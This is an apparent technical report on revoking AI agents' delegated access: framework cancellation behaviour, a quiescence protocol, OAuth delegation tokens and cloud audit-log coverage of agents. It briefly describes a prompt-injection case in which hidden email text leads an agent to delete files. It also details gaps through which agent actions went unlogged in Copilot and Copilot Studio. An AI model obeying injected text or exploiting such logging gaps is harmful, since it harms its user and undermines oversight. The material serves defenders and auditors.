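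The frameworks handled time limits just as unevenly. Three reported a timeout, but the action still happened. CrewAI made the caller wait past the deadline until the action finished. The OpenAI SDK didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but doesn't mislead them.

Khan found a more serious problem with approval steps, which pause an agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. In all five frameworks that offer such approvals, any other action the agent had started in the same step went ahead during the pause. In 1,000 random workflows he then generated in LangGraph, all 577 actions that ran alongside the approval step took place before anybody could decide, and none of the 363 that came after it did. A person may therefore click "reject" after the action they wanted to stop has already happened.

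How often this happens in practice is less clear. With real models in control, actions still went through in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written tasks that made the problem possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now dated, and newer ones may combine actions more or less often.

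Khan also tested Temporal, a more robust engine that many developers would use for long-running work. It records each completed step so that a job can resume after a crash. Unlike both versions of LangGraph, it did not repeat actions after a restart. But a step already under way still finished after cancellation unless it regularly reported its progress, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its replies to those reports.

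Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. After a cancellation, the gate blocks further actions from that run, whatever the framework does. In his tests, it added about a millisecond to each change and blocked every failure he had measured. It works only if the agent has no other route to its tools, and it can't undo an action it has already let through. For Ana, a gate in front of the project-tracking tool would have to cover calls from the scheduler as well as those from P.

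### Proving that nothing more can happen

An organisation with many services needs to know when the last piece of leftover work has lost its authority. Zhu and Wang call this state "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original source of authority, here it would be Ana's grant to P. Quiescence means no service covered by the check will accept another action under that grant. Ana can keep working, and so can W when it works for Ben.

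Their protocol, published in September 2026, works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the grant. Each grant has a version number, and the ledger moves Ana's from, say, 7 to 8. From then on, nobody can use version 7 to issue, extend or pass on access. The ledger also fixes a list of the services involved and of the messages already on their way between them.
2. The system finds everything that depends on version 7. This includes tokens and sub-agents, but also queued messages, timers, reservations and scheduled jobs.
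3. Each service installs a barrier, after which it refuses any action under version 7. If it accepted an action before the barrier, it issues a signed receipt for it.
4. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique number, and the receiving service must record whether it accepted the message, refused it or let it expire.
5. A separate program checks the signed reports and gives one of three verdicts.

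Retiring the grant doesn't stop existing work, so the barriers are essential. Suppose that the mail service installs its barrier at 14:01, the expense application at 14:03 and the project-tracking tool at 14:20. The exposure window then lasts 20 minutes, from 14:00 until the slowest service installs its barrier. At 18:00, the scheduler submits a job that depends on version 7 to the project-tracking tool, which refuses it. An action that a service accepted at 14:19 may still finish later, but it will have a receipt.

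Accounting for messages catches tasks in transit that separate checks would miss. X might report at 14:05 that it has no work left, having just sent its last task to W. W might have reported a moment earlier that it had received nothing. Both reports would be true, but the task would still be on its way. The protocol would detect it by matching the number on each sent message against the numbers on the received ones. Comparing only the totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel each other out.

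The verdict is "quiescent" if every service has installed its barrier and all work and messages are accounted for. It is "not quiescent" if the checker finds something that could still act, such as an open job. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting alone never changes it to "quiescent". A permanently unreachable service can therefore prevent an administrator from ever getting a "quiescent" verdict.

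Zhu and Wang prove that for some services, no checker can safely confirm that all work has stopped. When a provider offers no list of pending work and no way to install a barrier, having nothing left to do looks the same from outside as holding a delayed task that will run tomorrow. A checker that reports "quiescent" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe answer is "indeterminate", even when no work remains.

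The protocol also handles shared agents more carefully than a plain graph does, by recording which combinations of grants would be enough for a task and which one the task is using. If either Ana's or Ben's grant would be enough and Ana's is revoked, W can continue the task by switching to Ben's. The switch requires a new authorisation decision, and the task can't change or grow. Without the switch, W would keep using Ana's authority while Ben's grant hid the fact. If the task needs both grants, W has to stop, which covers the joint-payment case that VERA's rule gets wrong.

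To test the design, Zhu and Wang built a small version and ran 17 cases, all of which ended as expected. The most informative ones used the same late action, which a worker process had already scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | 2 | Accepted |
| Retired the grant without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
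| Retired the grant and installed a barrier | 2 | Rejected |
| The same, followed by a restart of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old records | 1 | Rejected |

The action and its timing were the same in the first three rows, so the comparison supports the claim that the barrier accounts for the difference in results. Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker, which rejected all 44 of the altered test-run records they gave it. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints in each record, so the checker could not detect the changes from a fingerprint mismatch and had to detect that the events themselves broke the rules.

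The services were labels in a program on one machine, not real providers, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. The same two people designed the protocol, the test cases and the checker, so perfect scores show that the program follows its design but are weak evidence of how it would handle a real outage or an uncooperative vendor.

For Ana's employer, the practical obstacle is step 3. The project-tracking tool receives only an API key, which doesn't identify the grant behind a call or the grant's version. The tool's developer would have to add that information and a barrier. Until then, an accurate report on P would read "indeterminate".

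The administrator can still approximate a barrier by hand. Cancelling the API key at the project-tracking company stops the job wherever its instructions are stored. It also helps to delete the job from the scheduler, but that removes only one entry, and X may have created another elsewhere. At 18:05 she should check the project-tracking tool for newly closed tasks.

### What revocation cannot undo

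An email that P sent at 13:59 stays sent. Zhu and Wang treat actions that a service accepted before its barrier as historical facts, and any repair as separate work that needs its own authorisation. Ana or a colleague may be able to ask for a refund or restore a deleted file, but P cannot because it no longer has access. Some losses, such as the disclosure of a confidential report, have no remedy.

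The employer may also be bound by agreements made after 14:00. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an agent is someone who can make agreements for another person, the principal. Actual authority is the permission the principal has given. Apparent authority arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Ending actual authority doesn't automatically end apparent authority, so an outsider who has had no notice of the change may still be able to hold the principal to an agreement.

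Suppose P has ordered supplies from the same company by email every week for a year, and the employer has always paid. The employer withdraws permission at 14:00, but at 14:20 X sends the usual order from an account that still works. The supplier has no reason to suspect anything and ships the goods. If X were a human assistant, the employer would probably still have to pay.

It is unsettled whether courts would reason the same way about software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent is not a legal agent. The traditional rule that an agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's consent therefore doesn't directly apply when P creates X. But the paper argues that the rule's purpose, protecting the principal's choice of whom to trust, applies even more strongly to software that can create sub-agents faster than anyone could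 review them.

A company is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming its software, however. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case concerned wrong information given to a customer, so it doesn't settle what happens after a company revokes an agent's access.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registration system in which both parties to a deal agree in advance on how either can withdraw an agent's authority. A withdrawal would then take effect in the contract and the software at the same time, and the supplier's system could refuse the 14:20 order. This is still a proposal, and it would help only with suppliers who joined. For now, an administrator who cuts off an agent that deals with outsiders should tell those outsiders directly, because prompt notice makes it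 much harder for them to claim later that they relied on the agent in good faith.

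## How a token can name both the user and the agent

If the token the file service received didn't identify the agent P, the service's log can't show whether Ana or P deleted the file that disappeared at 14:20.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for the token exchanges described earlier, describes two kinds of token that P could receive. An impersonation token identifies only Ana, so the service can't tell P apart from her. A delegation token also identifies P and shows that it is acting for Ana.

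Without its expiry time and signature, an impersonation token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://directory.example",
  "aud": "https://files.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "files.write"
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, the subject and the scope. A delegation token adds an actor claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://directory.example",
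  "aud": "https://files.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "files.write",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-p" }
}
```

Ana remains the subject because P is using her permissions. P obtains this token as follows:

1. P already holds a token about Ana, which it received when she approved its access. It also gets a token that proves its own identity.
2. P sends both to the cloud directory, Ana's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It specifies the file service and the scope it needs.
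3. The directory validates both tokens and checks whether P may act for Ana. Ana's token can include a field that names P for this purpose.
4. If its policy allows, the directory issues a new token, with Ana's identifier in the subject field and P's in the actor claim.
5. P calls the file service with the new token, and the service can log both identifiers.

If P leaves out the actor token in step 2, the result can only be impersonation. Even if P sends both tokens, the standard lets the directory decide whether the new token identifies both parties. An administrator who reads that a product supports token exchange therefore doesn't know which kind of token its agents will get. *AI Agent Identity*, an article from the identity software company ZITADEL, acknowledges this. ZITADEL's tokens can contain the actor claim, but its documentation calls both arrangements impersonation, and its audit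 trail records a "User impersonated" event.

### Chains of agents

When P passes part of its access to X, the directory can put one actor claim inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://directory.example",
  "aud": "https://files.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-x",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-p" }
  }
}
```

The outer claim identifies X, which is making the call, and the inner one identifies P, which had the access before. In a longer chain, the innermost claim would identify the first agent.

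Jones and colleagues require services to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the call. Earlier actors, including P, are "informational only". Suppose the administrator revokes P at 14:00 and the file service receives this token at 14:20. The service can see that the access came through P, but it can't refuse the call for that reason if it follows the standard. Somebody has to revoke X's token or X's own access. Nested claims are therefore more useful for investigating access afterwards than for revoking it. Zhu and Wang propose that services check an agent's whole line of descent before each consequential action, but services would need to get that information from another source.

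The history in the token is also only as reliable as the server that wrote it. P and X sign nothing, so the file service has to trust the last issuer's record of the earlier steps. If X's token comes from another company's server, that server may shorten the chain or start a new one. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. The standard also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges its token twice should appear twice. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace it back to the person who started it.

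Prasad and colleagues propose six formats to fill this gap. Some show a service the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure makes investigation harder, but a full chain can reveal to an outside company which employees and agents work together.

### Which agent, which copy and which task

An actor claim can contain several kinds of identifier, and some are far more useful than others after an incident. Suppose 400 employees use the same reporting assistant, each with a separate agent identity. Ana's agent, P, runs both on her laptop and in the cloud.

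| Identifier | Value in this case | Question it answers about the missing file |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The reporting assistant | Which product made the call? |
| Agent identity | P | Was it Ana's agent or somebody else's? |
| Running instance | The copy started on the laptop at 13:10 | Did the call come from the laptop or the cloud? |
| Task | "Tidy the Reports folder", given at 13:30 | Which instruction was the agent working on? |

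Ordinary OAuth tokens often identify the application, even in impersonation. The application identifier would show that software was involved, but an administrator who could disable only the application would cut off all 400 employees. South considers this identifier too uninformative to serve as an agent's identity. With the agent identity, the administrator can stop P alone. Identifying the instance matters if malware has infected the laptop while the cloud copy is working normally.

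The task identifier is the hardest to get right. A token that lasts 75 minutes can cover several tasks, so a task identifier inside it is reliable only if P gets a new token for each task. Giving every instance its own identity also creates more entries to manage. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends separate identities as a general principle, but its appendix lists them for sensitive or regulated data and suggests broader identities for other uses.

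### Three arrangements compared

Organisations can let an agent use a person's session, let it act for that person under its own identity, or give it an account that resembles a person's.

| Arrangement | What the service can record | What an administrator can revoke alone | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| P borrows Ana's session | Ana | Nothing, since ending the session also signs Ana out | P has all the access of her session, and its actions look like hers |
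| P acts for Ana under its own identity | Ana and P | P's identity, or Ana's delegation to P | The service may ignore P's identifier |
| P has its own user-like account | P's account | That account | The record may not show who asked P to act |

*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes borrowing a session as the most common shortcut. Kalyanasundaram, who wrote this workshop paper, works for the identity company WSO2. ZITADEL thinks people more often paste a personal access token into the agent's settings, but gives no figures. A pasted token makes revocation slightly easier, because Ana can usually cancel it and stay signed in. It doesn't help with attribution, because the log still shows only Ana. Giving the token fewer scopes limits the damage P can do but doesn't change the name in the log.

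Agents that operate a browser are a difficult case because they click the same buttons as Ana in the same session. South describes Web Bot Auth, a proposal for the agent's platform to sign each web request. A website could tell from the signature which platform the request came from, but not that P was acting for Ana.

The second arrangement is the best default for work that belongs to one person. Kalyanasundaram adds the condition that P must never be able to do anything Ana couldn't do herself. The arrangement fits less well when an agent works for a group. If W answers questions in a department's chat channel, Ana and Ben may have different permissions, but a token can name only one subject. South found no widely used protocol for agents that several people share.

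Microsoft offers the third arrangement through the agent's user accounts described earlier. Such an account has no password, can't hold privileged administrator roles and typically has permissions similar to a guest's. However, it can join groups, including those whose membership Entra ID determines automatically by rule, and it inherits their access. A rule written with human employees in mind might therefore give the agent's account access to a folder.

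A user-like account can also give people access they don't have themselves. If the agent can read the finance folder and Ben can't, Ben may be able to find out what is in it by asking the agent. The file service would record that the agent opened the file, but Ben's name would appear only in the agent's own logs, if its software recorded his request. This arrangement suits an agent with a job of its own, such as answering email in a shared mailbox, better than one that does tasks for individual users.

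### Proposed formats for agents

Several proposals try to make delegation more explicit or detailed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies Ana, and another identifies P and lists details such as its capabilities and limits. Ana signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what P may do and until when. In an ordinary exchange, only the directory's signature supports the claim that P may act for Ana. Here Ana's signature supports it too, although it is weaker evidence if software signs for her without showing her the terms.

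*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends the protocol that many websites use for signing in. It requires fields for the agent's type, model, provider and running instance, and recommends one for the task or conversation. It also defines a delegation chain in which each step records who delegated to whom, when and with which scopes. A service must check that each step's recipient is the next step's delegator and that no step adds permissions. Unlike the token exchange standard, OIDC-A calls for services to use the whole chain in access decisions, for instance to reject chains that are too long.

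However, OIDC-A makes the chain optional. The only delegation field it requires names whoever delegated most recently. In X's token that would be P, so an investigator might be unable to trace the delegation back to Ana.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), a proposal at the IETF, would add the agent to the consent step. When P's software sends Ana to approve its access, the request names P, so she approves a particular agent as well as an application. P must then prove its identity when it collects the token. WorkOS, another identity company, explains that the server uses this proof to check that P is the agent Ana approved, then issues a token that identifies Ana, the application and P. This would produce a delegation token without a separate exchange.

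*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) covers what happens after P's request enters a company's systems. A request may pass through many internal services, and the later ones may see only the service that called them. A transaction token travels with the request through these services. Raut proposes adding an actor claim to the token so that even the last service could record P. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would standardise the structure of the actor claim across transaction tokens and other token types, and add a field for the kind of actor.

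None of these proposals is an approved standard.

| Proposal | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| South and colleagues: three linked tokens | Research paper, January 2025 |
| Nagabhushanaradhya: OIDC-A | One author's specification, September 2025, with no sign of adoption by a standards body |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka: acting for users | Expired on 27 February 2026; IETF page lists it as no longer active |
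| Raut: transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft of 22 May 2026, expires on 23 November |
| McGuinness: common actor claim | Individual draft of 30 April 2026, expires on 1 November |
| Prasad and colleagues: actor chains | Individual draft of 15 June 2026, expires on 17 December |

IETF drafts expire after about six months unless somebody renews them, so expiry doesn't mean anyone rejected the idea. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation cites both OIDC-A and the draft on acting for users as ways forward. This support isn't independent, because Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissanayaka both contributed to the paper.

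An organisation that has to choose now would probably do best to use the existing actor claim. Raut's first version (2025) had separate fields called "actor" and "principal", but the current one uses the standard actor and subject fields. McGuinness also builds on the actor claim, as do Prasad and colleagues, so tokens that contain it are the most likely to work with whatever the IETF eventually approves.

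### Services that ignore the actor claim

The most practical objection is that an older service may discard the information. Software that reads these tokens normally ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so the file service could accept P's delegation token, find Ana in the subject field and log only her. The log would then look the same as it does under impersonation, even though the directory had done everything correctly.

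South recommends gateways for connecting agents to older systems, because a gateway can check a detailed token and swap it for the simple API key that the old service expects. The service may then receive nothing that identifies Ana or P.

One option is to keep the record at the gateway, which still has both identifiers when it makes the swap. ZITADEL recommends this where a service recognises only user identities. It works for calls that pass through the gateway, but an agent in Ana's browser can call the service directly. In the longer term, McGuinness's draft would let services and authorisation servers signal whether they support the actor claim. A directory could then decline to issue delegation tokens for a service that would ignore the claim.

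Neither reply helps with an outside service that bypasses the gateway and never changes its software. A separate account for the agent may be better there, despite its drawbacks, because even an old service can log an account name. To find out which services have the problem, an administrator can make a harmless call to each with a delegation token and check whether P's identifier appears in the log.

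### Authority without intention

A valid actor claim shows who held authority, but not whether the user wanted the action, which investigators often want to know. Suppose P reads an email with hidden text telling it to delete old reports, and obeys, an attack called prompt injection. The token correctly identifies Ana as the subject and P as the actor, and its scope permits deletion, but Ana didn't want the reports deleted. The record would look the same if she had asked P to clear out old drafts and P had misunderstood which files she meant.

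The claim identifies the agent to which the directory issued the token, which may not be the caller. If a thief copies an ordinary token and uses it, the log will show P as the caller. Binding the token to a key that P holds reduces this risk, unless the thief controls P.

Some proposals try to record what the user wanted. OIDC-A has a field for the purpose of a delegation, but ZITADEL points out that a purpose can't be enforced until somebody translates it into specific resources, actions and a time limit. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this. Ana might write that P may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones, and the model would turn this into a formal rule for her to check. South and colleagues wouldn't rely on her words alone, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They left testing the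 accuracy of the translations to future work.

Other proposals collect evidence of the user's approval. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual IETF draft, would combine proof of the user's consent with a record of the delegation. For purchases, South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses two signed records. The first contains the user's general instruction, and the second her approval of a specific purchase. If she has authorised purchases in advance, the agent can create the second record itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions in the first. The evidence then shows that the purchase met the conditions she stated, which may not match what she wanted.

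Approval of the exact action is much stronger evidence, but it is the most tiresome to collect. South warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. For the missing file, the best evidence would be Ana's signed approval to delete that file, but few people would use an agent that asked for approval every time.

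## What cloud audit logs record about agents

P's token may identify both Ana and P, but services seldom keep the tokens they accept, so an administrator investigating the missing file will usually have only log entries. Services differ in what they copy from a token into their logs, and some leave out the agent.

### From a token to a log entry

Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary, published the log entries behind one delegated action. In May 2026 he had a test agent send an email on behalf of a user, and four logs each recorded part of it:

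1. When the user consented, Entra ID's audit log recorded the new grant. The entry identified the user and the agent's blueprint, but not the agent.
2. When the agent obtained a token, a sign-in log recorded the user, the agent, the scopes and an identifier for the token.
3. When the agent called Microsoft Graph, the Graph activity log recorded the request, the token identifier, and ID numbers for the user and the agent. Nothing in the entry showed that the second number belonged to an agent.
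4. When Exchange sent the email, its log recorded the recipient, the subject line, the user, the agent, the blueprint and the token identifier.

Graeber used the token identifier to connect the last three entries. He needed more than one because Exchange had recorded the network address of a Microsoft server, while Graph had recorded the address the request originally came from. For P, that original address may be the only sign of whether the laptop copy or the cloud copy acted.

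In this test the agent's identity reached the final log entry. It can disappear at four points along the way:

| Point | How the agent's identity is lost | What the log shows instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | P uses Ana's browser session or a token she pasted | Ana |
| Gateway | The gateway swaps P's token for a shared API key | The key's owner |
| Service | The service ignores the agent's identifier or has no field for it | Ana, or an account that looks like a person's |
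| Export | The monitoring system drops or misreads the field | An ordinary user or application |

A service's audit log can omit the fact that a user is an agent, as happened in Microsoft Teams. Graeber gave an agent its own user account and had it post a link in a Teams channel. Teams showed readers that an agent had sent the message, but the audit entries recorded an ordinary user and had no agent field. Only the matching sign-in entry identified the sender as an agent.

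Organisations often export logs from many services to one monitoring system, where agents' activity may be misread. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognise the new values for agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), published by a monitoring company's research group, explains that agents' sign-in and activity entries have the same format as those of ordinary applications. An old rule may therefore catch a misbehaving agent but report it as an application.

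### Sign-in logs and audit logs in Microsoft Entra ID

Entra ID's sign-in logs record when an identity obtains a token. Its audit log records changes to the organisation's directory, such as new accounts and permissions. Neither would record P deleting Ana's file, because only the file service can log that.

Microsoft didn't create a separate audit category for agents. According to Microsoft's guide to these logs, creating a blueprint appears as "Add application", creating an agent identity as "Add service principal", and creating an agent's user account as "Add user". Several fields are meant to distinguish agents from everything else in those categories:

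- `initiatedBy` and `performedBy` identify who started a change and who carried it out, and `targetResources` identifies what changed.
- `agentType`, which can appear inside any of these, shows whether the identity is a blueprint, a blueprint principal, an agent identity or an agent's user account. For everything else the value is "notAgentic".
- `blueprintId` identifies the template an agent came from, which it may share with many others.

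Agents' sign-ins are spread over four logs, because an agent can use its own permissions or a person's. Microsoft offers an "Is Agent" filter, but no field states directly whether an agent was acting for somebody. Graeber worked out the following combinations by testing each case:

| How the agent acts | Sign-in log | `agentType` | `agentSubjectType` |
|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | Service principal | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |
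| Through its own user account | Non-interactive user | agenticAppInstance | agentIDuser |
| For a person | Non-interactive user | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |

In the last row, "notAgentic" is correct because it describes the token's subject, who is a person. An administrator who filtered out every entry containing that word would lose all of P's sign-ins for Ana.

The sign-in logs also show whether a token supports continuous access evaluation. In Graeber's tests, the logs recorded support for an agent that acted as itself but not for the agent that sent the email. Entra ID can therefore issue such tokens to agent identities, but the log entries don't show which events would make a service reject them.

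### Agents that the audit log marks as "notAgentic"

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log can identify agents. In its guide, as of May 2026, Microsoft tells administrators to check `agentType` and treat any value other than "notAgentic" as a sign of an agent. In its FAQ, as of June, it says audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities "by default". In April, it had listed the same limitation as a known problem of the preview version.

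In Graeber's first test, on 7 May, an agent added a new secret to a blueprint, a change that could let an attacker take over other agents. The audit entry contained both new fields, but `agentType` was "notAgentic" and `blueprintId` was empty. The entry also marked the blueprint as "notAgentic". The sign-in log identified the same agent correctly.

The guide therefore described the log's format correctly, and the FAQ was right about what an administrator could learn from it. Graeber tested one organisation's directory while the product was still in preview, so Microsoft may since have corrected the values. Microsoft's edition of the guide for Azure in China still described the fields the same way in September, but that doesn't show that Entra ID fills them in correctly. For now, it is safest to trust a value that indicates an agent and to treat "notAgentic" as uninformative.

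As workarounds, the FAQ suggests looking up the identity's object ID in the directory or using a correlation ID to find the matching sign-in. In Graeber's test, the audit and sign-in entries had different correlation IDs, so he had to match them by the agent's ID and the time. The audit entry was dated 59 seconds after the request that caused it. If an agent makes hundreds of calls a minute, matching by time could easily pick the wrong entry. The object ID is more reliable, but the administrator should look it up before anyone permanently deletes the agent.

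### Searching for a person and her agents

A search for everything Ana did can miss what agents did for her. Datadog, whose monitoring software includes its own AI agents, documents this problem in Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*. When one of its agents acts for Ana, the log puts the agent in the user fields and Ana in separate "delegator" fields. This query returns only the actions recorded under her own name:

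`@usr.id:<ANA>`

To include actions that Datadog's agents took for her, the administrator has to search both fields:

`(@usr.id:<ANA> OR @delegator.id:<ANA>)`

Suppose Ana makes 12 changes herself in one day. On her behalf, Bits SRE, one of Datadog's agents, makes 30, an agent she built with Datadog's Bits Agent Builder makes 5, and P makes 8 with her personal access token. The first query returns Ana's 12 changes and P's 8, because Datadog can't distinguish an outside agent from ordinary use of the token. The second adds Bits SRE's 30 if they all have the delegator fields. Datadog says most of that agent's actions have them, but some tool calls and investigations don't yet. Actions by agents built with Bits Agent Builder don't have the fields, so the second query may not find those 5. At best, it identifies 30 of the 43 agent actions as an agent's work.

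P would be easier to find if it went through Datadog's own tool server, because a search for `is_mcp_call:true` returns those calls. Datadog also records whether one of its agents acted in "interactive" mode, where a user was present and approved the action, or in "autonomous" mode, where a system trigger started it. Autonomous actions have no delegator, so neither query for Ana would find them.

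The delegator field could also help check whether a revocation worked. If a search for Ana as delegator returns any action that began after 14:00, one of Datadog's agents was still working for her. An empty result is much weaker evidence, because the search covers only the agents and actions that Datadog has added to the scheme.

### How the platforms compare

Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, has an entry for each call to the tool server that Amazon manages for agents. According to AWS, the entry contains the caller's identity, a session identifier, and a copy of the request and result. If the agent signs in through OAuth, further entries record the user's consent and each token issued. Later calls contain an identifier for the same sign-in session, so an administrator can trace a call back to the consent. To find calls to a particular tool, the administrator must search for its name without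 the prefix that the agent's software displays, because CloudTrail omits it.

When this tool server calls another Amazon service, it adds a marker to the request, and CloudTrail records the marker in the resulting entries. AWS describes the marker as a way to separate AI-driven actions from human ones. But it identifies the tool server, not the agent, and is missing if P runs Amazon's command-line program directly. Permission policies can also use the marker. One of Amazon's example policies lets agents read stored files through the tool server but not delete them. Under that policy, Ana could still delete files herself.

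Another CloudTrail field contains the account number of an outside company that a customer has given temporary access, according to AWS's *CloudTrail*. This number might identify the provider that runs P, but not P itself.

GitHub's audit log entries for agents include a flag showing that an agent acted, the person who started the work and often a session identifier, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) announced a new event that records when an agent's session starts, finishes or fails. The audit log covers the last 180 days of agent activity.

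GitHub sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a separate stream, which administrators have to turn on (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, GitHub, 2026). It truncates the content of records over one megabyte. The stream's documented fields don't include the session identifier, so connecting a prompt to the code change it caused may take extra work.

| Log | User | Agent | Running instance | Grant | Task |
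|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID sign-in logs | Yes, if the agent acts for one | Yes | Only clues, such as a network address | Scopes and a token identifier | No |
| Entra ID audit log | Yes, if a user made the change | Unreliable | No | Yes, when somebody creates it | No |
| CloudTrail, for Amazon's tool server | Yes | Only the client program, and only with OAuth | Tool session | OAuth sign-in session | The tool call, but not the user's instruction |
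| GitHub audit log | Yes | A flag that an agent acted | Agent session | Not documented | Start and end of the session |
| Datadog audit log | Yes, for delegated actions | Yes, for agents in the scheme | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

GitHub's log comes closest to identifying the task, because its session identifier can group all the changes from one piece of work. Combining these logs can introduce errors. GitHub records the person who started the agent's work as the "user", whereas Datadog puts the agent in its user fields, so a monitoring system that copied both into one column would mix people with agents.

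### Administrative changes and access to data

Cloud providers usually log administrative changes by default, but many don't log access to data unless the customer turns that logging on. CloudTrail classes calls to Amazon's tool server as "data" events, which customers generally have to enable and pay for. Google Cloud also logs administrative changes automatically but leaves most data access logging off by default. An organisation could therefore have a complete record of who gave P permission to use Ana's files but no record of which files P opened.

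The volume of entries is one reason for these defaults. An agent that makes four calls a second produces about 346,000 entries a day, and storing them costs money. A US senator shamed Microsoft for charging more for audit logs, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. An administrator has to decide before an incident which data logs are worth paying for, because a log turned on at 14:30 won't show who deleted a file at 14:20.

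### Missing and incomplete entries

An audit log can have gaps even when it is turned on. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without the audit log identifying it. Korman first noticed this by chance while testing other software, but a dishonest employee could cause it deliberately. He describes the log as empty, and heise's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the entry lacked the file's name. In each case, a search for the file would have missed the access.

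Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025. It didn't assign a public vulnerability number, because customers had nothing to install, and it told Korman it didn't plan to disclose the problem. Korman objected that organisations rely on these logs in investigations and lawsuits. His objection seems right, because customers needed to know that their existing records might be incomplete. Pistachio adds that another researcher had reported the same flaw a year earlier.

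Copilot's file access can be easy to overlook even when logging works properly. Audit logs record it as a Copilot interaction, so an investigator who searched only for ordinary file access by the user would miss it.

Administrative logs have had gaps too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) compared the events Microsoft promised to record with those that appeared in the logs. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours. Four kinds of change had left no entry: changing how users sign in to the agent, changing where it logs conversations, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log and extracted its data without leaving a record of these steps.

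Microsoft also rated this problem "important". All four events appeared when the researchers retested in October 2025, but by November two were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix, but in March 2026 it told the researchers that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells software that detects such changes, so it has a reason to publicise the gaps, but Microsoft had confirmed the original fault.

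Organisations can run the same kind of test. An administrator has a test agent perform a known set of actions, waits a day and checks that the log records every action with the right user and agent. She should repeat the test from time to time, since events whose logging Microsoft had fixed later went missing again. Anyone checking a revocation should also keep the researchers' 24-hour wait in mind, because a log may be empty soon after a revocation only because the entries haven't arrived yet.

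### What a complete record needs

For the missing file, a complete entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "14:20:07",
  "action": "delete",
  "resource": "Reports/draft-3",
  "user": "ana@company.example",
  "agent": "agent-p",
  "instance": "laptop-1310",
  "grant": "ana-to-p, version 7",
  "task": "run-52",
  "decision": "allowed by rule 12",
  "approval": "not required",
  "result": "completed"
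}
```

Because the entry records the grant and the decision, it can be used to check a revocation. If the administrator withdrew version 7 at 14:00, the entry shows that the service was still accepting it 20 minutes later, and the administrator can check rule 12 for the reason. Entra ID's sign-in logs list the access policies that applied when an agent obtained its token, but the file service makes its own decision when the agent calls. The file service should log refusals as well. A refused call at 14:20 is good evidence that the revocation worked, but if there is no entry, P could simply have been idle.

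The approval field should have a value even when the action needed no approval, because a blank could also mean that the approval record was lost. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from Auth0, which sells identity software, describes how to record approvals. Suppose P needs to export a customer list. P's software requests permission from the authorisation server, which sends a request to Ana's phone. P receives a token for the export only if she approves. The server logs the request and whether Ana approved it, refused it or let it expire.

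Auth0 also recommends giving each run of an agent an identifier, such as "run-52" in the example, and including it in the approval request, the agent's own logs and its calls to other services. The identifier points to Ana's instruction, so the instruction doesn't have to be copied into every log. Prompts can contain confidential information that the people who read logs have no right to see.

In Ana's case, the information for a complete entry is spread across three systems. The file service records which file P deleted, the cloud directory has the grant, and P's own software has the task.

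## Recording agent actions on a device and joining them to cloud records

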